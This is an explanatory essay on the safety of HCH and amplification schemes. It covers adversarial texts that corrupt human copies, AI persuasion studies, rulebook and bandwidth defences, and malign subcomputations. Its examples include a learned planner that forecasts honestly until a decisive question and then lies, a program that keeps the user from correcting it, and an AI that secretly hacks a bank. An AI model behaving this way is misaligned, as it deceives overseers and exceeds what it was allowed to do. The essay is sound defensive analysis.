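FAR.AI rates the incentive to exploit the helper as low for imitative amplification and high for training on a learned reward. But it rates the ability to do so as high for amplification and medium for reward training, because a model that consults copies of itself may know its own weak points. One adversarial answer could then "infect" the rest of the question tree. FAR.AI rates the overall risk as medium for amplification and high for reward training. These ratings are subjective, and FAR.AI adds that a model may find it easier to recognise an attack on itself than to invent one.

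Researchers deliberately searched for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, by training another program to beat it. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the new program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined far more positions per move than it needed to be superhuman. Adding more copies of H might likewise leave a deep weakness in place. However, Go programs are very different from people, and nobody has found a human weakness that can be exploited as reliably as this one.

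### Experiments on persuasion

No experiment has tested whether a short text can turn a careful researcher against their own project. Researchers have measured how far text can shift people's opinions, and AI systems are now better at shifting them than skilled people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

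The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some came back for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
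| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the typing speed and message length of the coached debaters, it made about 12 claims and only tied with them.

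The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is worrying for a copy of H with an hour to judge a dense answer on an unfamiliar subject. Knowledge of the issue helped a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

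Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a much weaker kind of exposure. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

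The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation by 0.36. If support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect could easily be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The gap is partly explained by how seldom the covert argument came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the covert group never encountered it. But rarity can't explain the whole gap, because adjusting for exposure only raises the covert effect to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings moved no further than the rest. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming the policy in a conversation, compared with 212 for the open arguments.

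A stray remark in an answer about mites is like the covert condition, and these results suggest it would have little effect. The question a copy has to answer is more like the open condition, because the copy must give it full attention for an hour. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies, but this is less reassuring for HCH. Most people can ignore a persuader or change the subject, but a copy of H has to read what it receives in order to do its job.

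### From opinions to goals

Changing someone's opinion is a much smaller effect than changing their goals. Participants in these studies somewhat changed their views on a policy, but nobody asked them to deceive a colleague, abandon a project or keep their new view secret. Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and a person's commitment to honesty should be much harder to shift.

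The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to a test of action. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. However, the AI worked by explaining what a donation would achieve, which could move someone who already wanted to help children without giving them a new goal. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation.

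The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. That suggests the conversations rarely caused lasting conversions, but it does little to protect HCH, because a copy writes its answer within the hour, before the effect has had time to fade.

Other experiments suggest that misleading people is easier than recruiting them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. But arguing for the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts they then wrote, whereas arguing against it had a large effect. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs. If H behaved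 similarly, a misled copy might answer its own question badly without promoting the falsehood. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but did not make them more confident. A copy that has only lost confidence might hedge or give up, which would make its answer worse but is much less dangerous than working against the rest of the tree.

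The experiments also report the average effect of a persuader on many people, most of whom met it once or a few times, whereas what matters in HCH is the worst of the enormous number of inputs that one person meets. We can infer very little about the effect of that input from an average shift of 13 points. None of the AI persuaders had thousands of tries at the same person, with the person's memory erased after each one, which is roughly what somebody with a good simulation of H would have. On the other hand, H would be a carefully chosen expert who expected manipulation, and the participants were mostly members of the public.

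These studies make it quite likely that text could mislead a copy of H, especially a long text full of claims the copy can't check. They provide much weaker evidence that a text could turn H against the people H works for, and almost none that a short string could do it.

### Refusing dangerous questions

Udell's main defence is a rulebook that H agrees to follow before the tree starts. It would tell H never to run an unconstrained search over possible computations, and to answer political or decision-theoretic questions with a message such as "I cannot safely answer". If D is the set of forbidden questions, the new policy H′ is

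H′(q, f) = "I cannot safely answer" if q is in D, and H(q, f) otherwise.

Udell describes a tree of copies that follow H′, a function from questions to an enlarged set of answers that includes refusal. This tree is less capable than the original, but he hopes it is more reliably aligned. Refusals also affect questions outside D, because a copy may need help with a forbidden part of a permitted question. In the honeybee tree, a question about pesticide residues is plain chemistry, but a copy who asks whether the county should have banned the pesticide would get a refusal and have to decide how to proceed without an answer.

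If every copy that received a refusal also had to refuse, even rare refusals would stop a large tree from answering. A tree of 1.1 billion nodes would almost always refuse if one question in a thousand were forbidden. Copies would therefore have to work around missing answers and say that they had done so. Copies higher in the tree might omit those notes, as they might any other caveat.

Udell thinks the writers of a rulebook can guard against dangerous texts without foreseeing each one, by banning whole regions of thought, including many harmless questions. He argues that people have been thinking for a very long time and have produced few texts that convert careful readers, so ordinary human reasoning must be an inefficient way of finding such texts. Nobody has a comparable record for a program that searches through all strings or all proofs. A tree that sticks to human ways of thinking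 should therefore meet few adversarial questions, including kinds that nobody has imagined.

The rule against searches is the more convincing half of this defence, because it can prevent a dangerous text from ever appearing. The rule about topics is harder to apply, because H has to start reading a question to see whether the rulebook forbids it. H can recognise a manifesto and put it down after a paragraph, but the rule doesn't protect H from a text that does its damage in the first line. William Saunders, another alignment researcher, suggested to Udell that two AI assistants could first debate whether a question was too manipulative for H to see. Udell also borrows an idea from Christiano in which extra copies inspect the records of other copies for signs of bad faith and remove the offenders from the tree. This roughly doubles the computation, and the inspectors are also H, so a converting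 argument in a record might convert them too.

H must also follow the rulebook. A reader of Udell's paper pointed out that H might face much stronger reasons to break it than any H met during training. A decent person would break almost any rule to prevent a catastrophe, and an adversarial question could convince H that a catastrophe is coming. A rule that H never breaks would protect the tree from such false alarms, but H would also follow it when the catastrophe was real.

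Udell accepts that this defence makes the tree slower and less useful than rival systems. If safety depends on a careful team staying ahead of less careful ones, the defence reduces that lead.

### Wei Dai's objections

Dai thought Udell was overselling these remedies. One of his objections concerns adversaries outside the tree, such as a hostile AI. Even if the tree avoids every dangerous search, an outsider could search for an innocent-looking message that, once the copies start working on it, leads one of them to write an adversarial question for another.

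The message could be a legitimate mathematical problem. The root finds nothing wrong with it and splits it into parts. Several levels down, a copy combines some of the results into an argument that converts whoever reads it. No copy has broken the rulebook, and screening the incoming message could not have caught the argument, because it didn't exist until the copies assembled it. To design such a problem, the outsider would have to predict in detail how H divides up work, which would be extremely hard from a distance. It would be much easier for someone with a stolen copy of a model trained to imitate H, who could try millions of messages in private.

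Udell replied that he had been imagining a world in which no AI-assisted adversary had access to the tree. He only wanted it to withstand inputs that it might encounter, and could avoid, in its own research. AI systems that argue better than champion debaters are now widely available, but designers could still try to keep adversaries who use them from reaching the tree. In Udell's description of HCH, each copy works in a sealed office with a library and a powerful computer that has no internet connection. The designers could fill the library with older material and let only trusted people ask questions. But the honeybee tree needs last autumn's inspection records to do its job, and anyone who can write to those records can send text to H.

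Dai's other objection is about the questions the rulebook refuses. He cited the writer Jason Crawford, who asks how moral and social progress can keep up with progress in science and technology. If HCH answers scientific questions but refuses political ones, it widens the gap between the two. Dai also noted that some decision-theoretic questions arise from other people's actions, such as a rival's threat or a possible partner's offer of a deal. Under the rulebook, people would have to face these without the tree's help.

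Udell conceded the point about politics. He thinks people reason so badly about it that a first system should avoid the subject. HCH would instead help researchers design a better aligned second system, which could help with politics later. This plan is reasonable if designing the second system is purely technical, but it may not be, because somebody has to decide whose wishes that system should follow and what it should do when they conflict, and the tree would not help with either decision.

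Decision theory worried Udell more, because he thought researchers would probably need a good deal of it to finish the work on alignment. He hoped copies could study the necessary parts and avoid the most dangerous ones, as some careful people already have, but he called this answer inadequate and said the subject needed a separate project. The rulebook would have to make an exception for the copies studying decision theory, who would also be the most likely to come across a credible threat.

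## Limiting how much each copy reads

In October 2016 Christiano proposed letting each copy read only a tiny piece of any text. The pieces would be simple enough for people to check in advance that none of them would turn H against the task, and many copies would divide a longer text between them. Unlike a rulebook, this defence doesn't depend on H recognising a dangerous text in time.

Christiano separates this from the easier problem of random lapses. One day in a million, H might feel an irresistible urge to cause destruction, but several copies working together would rarely feel it at the same time. He calls this use of groups reliability amplification. It doesn't help against a text that corrupts H every time, because every copy that reads the text will be corrupted. An attack is any series of messages that makes H stop cooperating. Security amplification is the problem of organising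 copies of H so that the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on one copy.

### The argument from complexity

Christiano measures complexity by how hard an input is to find. He imagines H picking questions at random, by any method that isn't deliberately malicious. If µ(Q) is the chance that H picks question Q, its complexity in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

A question with one chance in a thousand has a complexity of about 10 bits, and each further bit halves the chance.

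Let kA be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k0 the complexity at which questions become too simple to break down. If kA is greater than k0, copies can split any question of complexity kA or more until every piece is below kA and therefore safe. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person.

Suppose kA is 40 bits, k0 is 20 bits, and each split makes a question at least 5 bits simpler (all invented figures). A group that splits its question once is safe up to 45 bits, because its members see only pieces below 40 bits. That group can take H's place in a larger group, which is safe up to 50 bits. After twelve rounds, the simplest attack has at least 100 bits, and finding it by random search would take about 10¹⁸ times as many tries as finding an attack on H alone.

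A piece isn't automatically simpler than the question it came from. Christiano supposes that half the time H picks a question by taking a random question and choosing one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If every question has N sub-questions, and Q′ comes up under the parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

So Q′ is simpler than any parent that has less than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability. Roughly, this means nobody should be able to guess the parent from the sub-question. In the honeybee tree, one copy was asked how many days last winter were too cold for bees to fly. If a thousand equally likely questions could lead to that one, and N is 10, it is at least 50 times as probable as its parent, which makes it at least 5.6 bits simpler. A sub-question that quotes its parent in full has only one possible parent, so the formula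 allows it to be more complex than that parent.

Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition of complexity and expects someone to find a better one. Whatever the definition, his argument needs all of the following:

- Copies have a way to split a question without any of them first reading it whole.
- The measure of complexity reflects how hard attacks are to find.
- Every question above k0 splits into strictly simpler pieces, and the answers to the pieces are enough to answer the question.
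- Every question that is too simple to split is safe for H to read.
- A group cooperates as long as all its members do.

The answers that a copy reads have to be as safe as the questions, since an attack can arrive in either.

### Working on text that nobody reads whole

An ordinary HCH tree fails the first requirement because the root reads the outside question before splitting it. Christiano's alternative is meta-execution, which builds on the references in Strong HCH. Everything in the system is a message, a short text that can include labels that stand for other messages or for copies of H. The first copy sees something like "What should an agent in state [1] do after receiving input [2]?" It can look at the message behind a label, create a new copy, send a message to a copy, or reply. The message behind a label is also short and usually has labels of its own, so a copy can direct work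 on a book without reading a page of it.

References also let a few simple questions cover many cases. Ought's example of a node's workspace begins with the question "What is 351 * 5019?" There are 8.1 million questions like this one, each multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit number. If H could receive only 100 million different inputs, these questions alone would use up about 8% of them. With references, the single question "Multiply [1] by [2]" replaces them all, and other copies deal with the digits.

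One of Christiano's test cases is an H who fails on seeing, or even thinking of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy might see only the word "playing" and answer questions about it. Another would learn that a sentence containing the phrase asserts that [1] has property [2], and a third that [2] means lacking property [3]. Together they could work out what the sentence means without any of them seeing the phrase. An attacker could still set a problem that leads some copy to write the phrase. Christiano suggests that copies vary their wording at random, which would make it hard for an attacker to make them produce any particular unusual phrase.

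Christiano spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project, which made him considerably more optimistic about such claims. He later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

### How small the pieces would have to be

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, contrasts two versions of H. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much as fits in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and passes everything else along unread. Someone could therefore record what a low-bandwidth H does with every possible input and replace H with a giant lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could.

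Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ possible inputs (27 bits) contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (100 bits). He isn't sure where between the two attacks would begin. Both figures are intuitions, though he has a plan for testing the lower one. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about two million a year. He guesses that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, so a year of their work might be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions. He would be surprised if this turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed person.

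Saunders converts the two figures into amounts of text and images. The last row of the table is a separate calculation using ten bits per word.

| What a copy reads | Bits per unit | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Random lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 | 20 |
| Words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English, by Saunders's figures | 2.6 | 10 | 38 |
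| Words of typical English, at ten bits a word | 10 | Under 3 | 10 |

Saunders's figure of 2.6 bits a word for typical English looks too low, because it would make each word a choice among only about six equally likely options. It is close to a well-known estimate of the information in a single English letter, so Saunders may have counted letters as words.

Udell, citing Saunders, gives Christiano's safe length as about six common English words. At ten bits a word, that is 60 bits, or about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, in the range where Christiano is unsure. Six words would fit into 27 bits only if each were a choice among about 22 options, which might be true of very predictable sentences but not of six common words in any order.

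Word counts are only a rough guide, however, because the permitted set doesn't have to contain every short string. It could include a long, routine question such as "Is the inspection date in [1] earlier than the date in [2]?" and leave out millions of odd two-word phrases.

A 2,000-word essay that might be meant to convert its reader contains 20,000 bits at ten bits a word, or about 750 pieces of 27 bits. Combining the pieces two at a time takes 749 combinations in about ten rounds. Each combination must also be a permitted input, so the copies that combine pieces work mostly with labels. No copy sees more than two or three words of the essay at once.

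Trying all 10⁸ inputs on H at a minute each would take about 190 years of continuous work, or over 800 years of ordinary working weeks. A big project could hire 800 testers for a year, but it would be testing those people instead of H. Testing 10³⁰ inputs on H would take about 10²⁴ years. Random sampling takes less time but can miss attacks. If an attack has one chance in 10⁸ of coming up on each question, 10⁸ random questions will miss it 37% of the time.

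The limit also has to cover everything a copy has read by the time it replies. A copy that receives a 27-bit question and three 27-bit answers could be in any of about 10³² situations, more than the number Christiano considers unsafe. To stay within 27 bits overall, it could read a 24-bit question and three yes-or-no answers. Each copy then does much less, so the tree needs far more copies.

The persuasion experiments give little guidance on how much a copy can safely read, because even the AI limited to a person's writing pace made far more claims per conversation than 27 bits could hold.

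### Questions that resist division

Some human abilities may disappear when a task arrives in pieces. Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, uses translation as an example. A bilingual person translates a sentence using knowledge that they can't put into words and can apply only when they see the whole sentence. Copies who each see only one word can't use that knowledge.

When Dai asked how meta-execution would cope with an ambiguous 20-word sentence, Christiano sketched a method. Copies try cutting the sentence in two at each of the 19 possible places, list the plausible meanings of both halves, and ask which meanings fit together. They find the meanings of each half the same way. He conceded that finding the less obvious reading might require searching a large database of sentences, and that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. A 20-word sentence can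 be cut down to single words in about 1.8 billion ways. It contains only 210 different phrases, so storing answers would save a lot of repetition, but each phrase can have several meanings.

Christiano responds to the general problem by splitting tasks anyway and accepting that the tree will lose some abilities. It might know no French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. He cares about whether the restricted tree is universal, meaning that enough copies could still become arbitrarily capable by reasoning and by using outside sources well, including human translators. He admits that such a tree would never solve some problems that a single person can.

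Christiano has some evidence from images. Saunders quotes his account of three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support that with a claim about the angle between two lines. If they still disagree at the end, the judge may look at one pixel. Christiano thinks the honest player can win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify images by following the argument in reverse. A reader of Saunders's essay replied that this works only where people can explain what distinguishes one image from another. Most of us can tell two similar-looking friends apart in photographs without being able to say how. The three rounds were informal and used easy pictures, so they don't resolve that objection.

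### Safe pieces and harmful combinations

Splitting a task is much like writing a program, and a program can have bugs even if every instruction in it is harmless. Dai raised this worry about meta-execution, and Christiano had already acknowledged that the method removes only weaknesses that come from H.

One of Christiano's examples shows how dividing a question into sensible parts can lead to a bad plan, even when nobody in the tree wants that outcome and no single message is an attack. A copy has to decide what to do for a user. It asks one copy "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks another copy "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description will be wrong somewhere, and the second copy has to find the plan that fits it best, mistakes included. That plan might involve keeping the user from correcting the description.

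When Dai asked what a copy should do instead, Christiano suggested that it ask what it should do given that the description is its best guess about the user's values. A copy answering that question has a reason to check with the user first. Likewise, instead of asking for the fastest way to make toast, a copy should ask for the fastest way that leaves the user in control. This works well for these two examples, but somebody has to notice every division that needs repair. Christiano accepts that being sensible isn't enough and that H would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He expects this to go well mainly because he expects the theory to improve.

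Tracing a mistake back through thousands of fragments is also difficult. In the discussion of Dai's essay, Saunders suggested designing the tree so that a copy could start from a wrong word in the output, find which copy produced it, and check what that copy had been told. Dai replied that a translation might depend on which of two meanings is more likely. If two huge subtrees estimate the likelihoods and the tree picks the wrong meaning, the error can't be traced back from any single faulty word. All the copies might also share a mistaken theory of grammar. Saunders didn't think a tree could recover from that partway through, though correcting its final output might help.

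An argument can likewise be harmful as a whole even if each step looks fine. Copies could protect themselves from an argument's rhetoric by asking "Does [1] follow from [2] and [3]?" at every step. Christiano considers an argument that no amount of splitting would stop, because it convinces H directly, again when H reviews a summary of the reasoning, and at every further level of review. He finds it hard to think of a plausible example that is also plainly wrong, and isn't sure that believing such an argument would be a mistake.

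### Influence through short messages

A tight limit can stop a long manifesto from converting one copy after another, because a converted copy can't pass on the whole text that converted it. Udell values the limit for this reason. But a converted copy can mislead the copy above without converting it. If the copy above asks whether a pesticide is safe, a false "yes" takes only one bit. The limit therefore has to prevent the first conversion, because it does little to stop a converted copy from lying.

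Short messages can also steer the tree, one question at a time, even when every copy is honest. If the limit covers everything a copy reads, no single copy can receive a long argument in instalments, but the tree as a whole still can. For example, one answer mentions that some records are missing, the next copy asks who could have removed them, and twenty levels later most of the tree is investigating a cover-up. Each of these messages might pass a test on its own.

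Christiano recognises that a group can select for patterns that spread through it, including patterns with harmful aims. He thinks that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups, as well as to individuals, would probably solve this, though he says the tools for analysing the problem are missing and finds it quite confusing. His confidence is hard to share because testing single inputs reveals little about what a sequence of them will do.

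### What happens to H's judgement

In the original honeybee tree, the copy who looked up October's mite counts noticed, without being asked, that a third of the hives had no record. Under a 27-bit limit, no copy sees the file. One copy compares [1] with [2], another sorts a list by its labels, and the median comes back as 5 mites per 100 bees. No copy reports the missing records unless someone included an instruction to count blank entries.

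Dai's main objection is that the case for HCH relies on H's character and good sense, but people use much of their good sense without being able to describe it. They form an idea of the person they are helping, notice that a request is ambiguous, and weigh what the person asked for against what the person would want. Dai expects copies who see only fragments to be too literal and often miss a sentence's second meaning. Asking outside experts for the missing knowledge involves the same trade-off, because long exchanges could corrupt the experts and short ones would leave out what the experts can't put into words.

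Saunders agrees that a low-bandwidth system no longer learns to reason from humans. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, including how to divide tasks safely, what it means for a division to be safe, and how to approach philosophical questions in tiny steps. The system would then learn what they had worked out. A high-bandwidth H could work out some of this along the way. Saunders therefore warns against combining the intuitive appeal of a tree of thoughtful people with Christiano's optimism, which is about the low-bandwidth version.

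Dai asked why anyone would use people as "human transistors" instead of writing the algorithm directly. Christiano gave two reasons. The first, which he considers more important, is that the explicit method might be far too slow to run, and training a model to imitate the tree could make it fast enough to compete with other AI. The second is that a person with small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code. The first is a reason to use amplification in training, but it applies equally to an algorithm and doesn't restore any of H's judgement. The second does support having a person in the tree, but how strongly depends on how much a person can add after reading three words.

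Part of the dispute was about the word "corrigible". Dai took it to include understanding the user about as well as a person would. Christiano meant that a system tries to help and doesn't undermine people's ability to correct it, however limited its understanding. Dai's example was an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence that should be easy to avoid. He hopes to find a small core of simple reasoning steps that never works against the user and becomes more competent as the tree grows. He agrees that such a core couldn't reliably detect ambiguity at first, and calls Dai's argument "a reasonable but not decisive objection". If amplification works at all, he gives about even odds that it will use a core that people understand explicitly, rather than a messier one learned from humans.

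Saunders suspects that copies with plenty of information could be competent but corruptible, while tightly restricted copies might be safe but not competent enough. He doesn't know whether a limit in between would make them both safe and competent enough. A reader of his essay proposed having a high-bandwidth tree design the rules for a low-bandwidth one. This could work if, say, a tree of 10¹⁵ copies is large enough to write good rules but small enough to avoid attacks that would probably corrupt a tree of 10²⁰. But a corrupted high-bandwidth tree could produce rules that contain an attack on the people who check them.

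## Harmful optimisation started by the tree's own searches

A copy of H that reads only a few words at a time can still start a computer program that tests a billion candidates. Some of the tree's answers may therefore come from processes that don't share H's aims. A malign subcomputation is a process inside the tree that pursues its own aims through the answers it returns.

Careful people could start a harmful optimisation process in two ways. A node might search a huge collection of programs, plans or hypotheses and pick one that does well because it pursues a goal H never chose. Or many nodes might follow written instructions and together run a program that none of them understands. Both can happen without a persuasive text or a copy that has stopped wanting to help, so choosing trustworthy people doesn't rule out either.

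### Selecting a program with aims

The best-known account of the first route is about trained AI systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "mesa-optimization" for cases where a learned model is itself an optimiser. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible plans, strategies or actions according to some objective. This includes a chess program that compares thousands of moves, but not a table of stored answers, however good the answers are. An inner optimiser is an optimiser that some outer process has selected.

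In machine learning, the outer process is usually gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a model in small steps to improve its score. Only the score affects the adjustments, so a model with a strange objective survives if that objective leads to good scores during training. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points to "the conspicuous absence of a formal connection" between the objective used for selection and the objective of whatever is selected.

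The analogy with HCH is loose, because in the tree people do the selecting. Unlike gradient descent, a person can read the winning program, ask why it works, and reject it if something looks odd. But H can easily lose this advantage by writing a test and having a computer keep whatever passes. The selection is then as blind as gradient descent, and H sees only the winner. H might also train a neural network as part of some research, in which case the original problem arises directly inside the tree.

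Yudkowsky calls the underlying difficulty "X-and-only-X". It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to test whether it does only that and doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to emit mobile phone signals. Christiano's approach interested Yudkowsky because exact imitation would avoid this difficulty, since an exact copy of a person has that person's properties and no others. An open-ended search inside the tree reintroduces the difficulty. As Christiano put it, selecting for X is liable to produce something that optimises for Y, and its actions then serve both.

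If a scheming program can exploit a weakness in H's test, a program with no aims might exploit it by accident. Some alignment researchers therefore think that talk of inner aims is a distraction and that the real fault is in the test, which H should fix. A test that no program could exploit would solve both problems, but for most hard questions nobody knows how to write one. Inner aims still matter, because a program that is looking for a weakness will find ones that chance would almost never hit.

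### A forecast that fails once

Suppose the honeybee tree is asked whether the county should approve a new pesticide. One node has 10,000 daily readings of hive weight, with matching records of the weather and of which farms sprayed which older chemicals. It asks for the shortest program that computes the hive weights from the other records, and it plans to use that program to forecast what would happen if every farm sprayed the new product.

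Preferring short programs is sensible because a program much shorter than the list of readings must have captured some regularity in them, while one that only lists the readings fits them perfectly but predicts nothing. The node also holds back 2,000 readings to test the programs. The candidate programs and their lengths are invented for this example.

| Candidate | Length in bits | 8,000 readings used in the search | 2,000 readings held back | Forecast for the new pesticide |
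|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the 8,000 readings, then zeros | 64,000 | Fits | Fails | Zero |
| Rules about weather, flowers and sprays | 6,000 | Fits | Fits | Hives lose a third of their weight |
| A planner whose goal is to get the pesticide used | 5,900 | Fits | Fits | No change |

The planner predicts that accurate forecasts will keep it in use, so it forecasts as well as it can until it gets a question whose answer decides whether farms spray. Testing it on the held-back readings can't expose this, because a false forecast of any of those readings wouldn't further its goal. The node picks the planner because it is the shortest program that passes the test.

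A more cautious node could keep every program that fits and give each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. This barely helps here, because the planner is 100 bits shorter than the honest rules and so gets about 10³⁰ times their weight. If it were 10 bits longer than the honest rules, it would get about a thousandth of their weight and do little harm.

So a lot depends on the programs' lengths, and it isn't obvious that the planner would be shorter. It has to understand hives as well as the honest program does, and also work out that somebody is testing it and which question matters. A program with the same reasoning ability that simply reported its best forecast could skip those last two steps. On the other hand, accurate forecasting is a good temporary strategy for a great many goals, and only one goal is to forecast honestly, so the shortest program might well have one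 of the many.

The chance of finding a planner also depends on how the node searches. If it tries every program in order of length, each extra bit doubles the work. A tree of 1.1 billion nodes that each tried a billion programs would cover everything up to about 60 bits, which is almost certainly too short for a planner that could finish running in a reasonable time. Gradient descent and similar methods reach much longer programs because they start from one candidate and keep improving it. A tree would also use these methods to get good forecasts, so the most useful searches are also the most likely to find a planner.

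### The malign prior argument

The purest version of this worry concerns the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every possible program, weights each by its length as above, drops those that contradict the data so far, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can carry this out in full, but a node with an enormous budget might try to approximate it.

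Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be "malign". *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts that argument, though its own author says it never made sense to them. Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which considers several programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Others simulate the Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning of time. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and reports what they say the person will type.

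That last program sounds absurdly roundabout, and it would take an unimaginable time to run. But the prior counts only length, and the laws of a universe might be quite short to write down. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some short program describes a universe in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Its inhabitants realise that somebody elsewhere may be using the prior to make important decisions.
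3. They take control of some easily described part of their universe, which a short program could read as its output, and write there exactly the data that this decision-maker has seen so far.
4. When the decisive question comes, they write whatever answer gets them what they want.

This program and the honest one both have to describe a universe and specify where in it to find the output. The honest program must single out one keyboard in our entire universe. The strangers can write their output somewhere easy to describe, and they need to consider only people whose decisions are worth influencing.

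Suppose each set of laws takes 1,000 bits and the keyboard's location takes 300, so the honest program has 1,300 bits. If the strangers' output takes 50 bits to locate and another 150 to match to the right decision-maker, their program has 1,200 bits and gets about 10³⁰ times the honest program's weight. If the matching takes 300 bits instead, their program has 1,350 bits and the honest program gets about 10¹⁵ times as much weight as theirs. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to calculate the real ones.

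*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains the objection that the prior is reasoning correctly, a view its author once held and later somewhat revised. On this view, if the evidence suggests that we are inside a simulation whose owners are about to interfere, we should believe it too, and calling it an attack is a mistake. But this objection would widen the problem, because any system that models a world more complicated than itself has to reason abstractly about what might be producing its observations. If H thought hard about who might want to simulate the tree, H could end up deferring to these imagined simulators without running any programs.

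Others doubt that the argument would hold if it were stated carefully and formally. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader pointed out that any real system could only approximate the Solomonoff prior, and that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation. A tree of limited size could only predict approximately, and even a modest cap on running time would exclude every program that has to simulate a universe before answering. Unlimited HCH has no such cap, so people who treat the infinite tree as the ideal have the most reason to worry about Xu's strangers.

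### Running a program nobody understands

The second route does not require a search. Yudkowsky's 2018 challenge to Christiano starts from their shared view that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned.

Yudkowsky argues that a kind person who carries out one step of a huge program has no way to make the program kind. His argument reverses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a room who speaks only English and answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used the case to argue that following rules isn't the same as understanding. Yudkowsky supposes instead that the room as a whole does understand Chinese. The person inside still doesn't, so they have no way to get their own taste in food into a restaurant order that the room writes.

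A copy of H might be asked only, "You are in state 14 and the square holds a 1. What should you write, and where should you move?" It would look up the rule, write a 0 and move left without knowing whether the program was designing a vaccine or a poison. Yudkowsky adds that it wouldn't help to let people break the rules when their conscience told them to, because nobody can tell which symbol would do good.

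Christiano replied that his case had never relied on aligned parts adding up to an aligned whole. He wrote that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble". He plans to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them into more capable ones without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned people could still carry out unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one".

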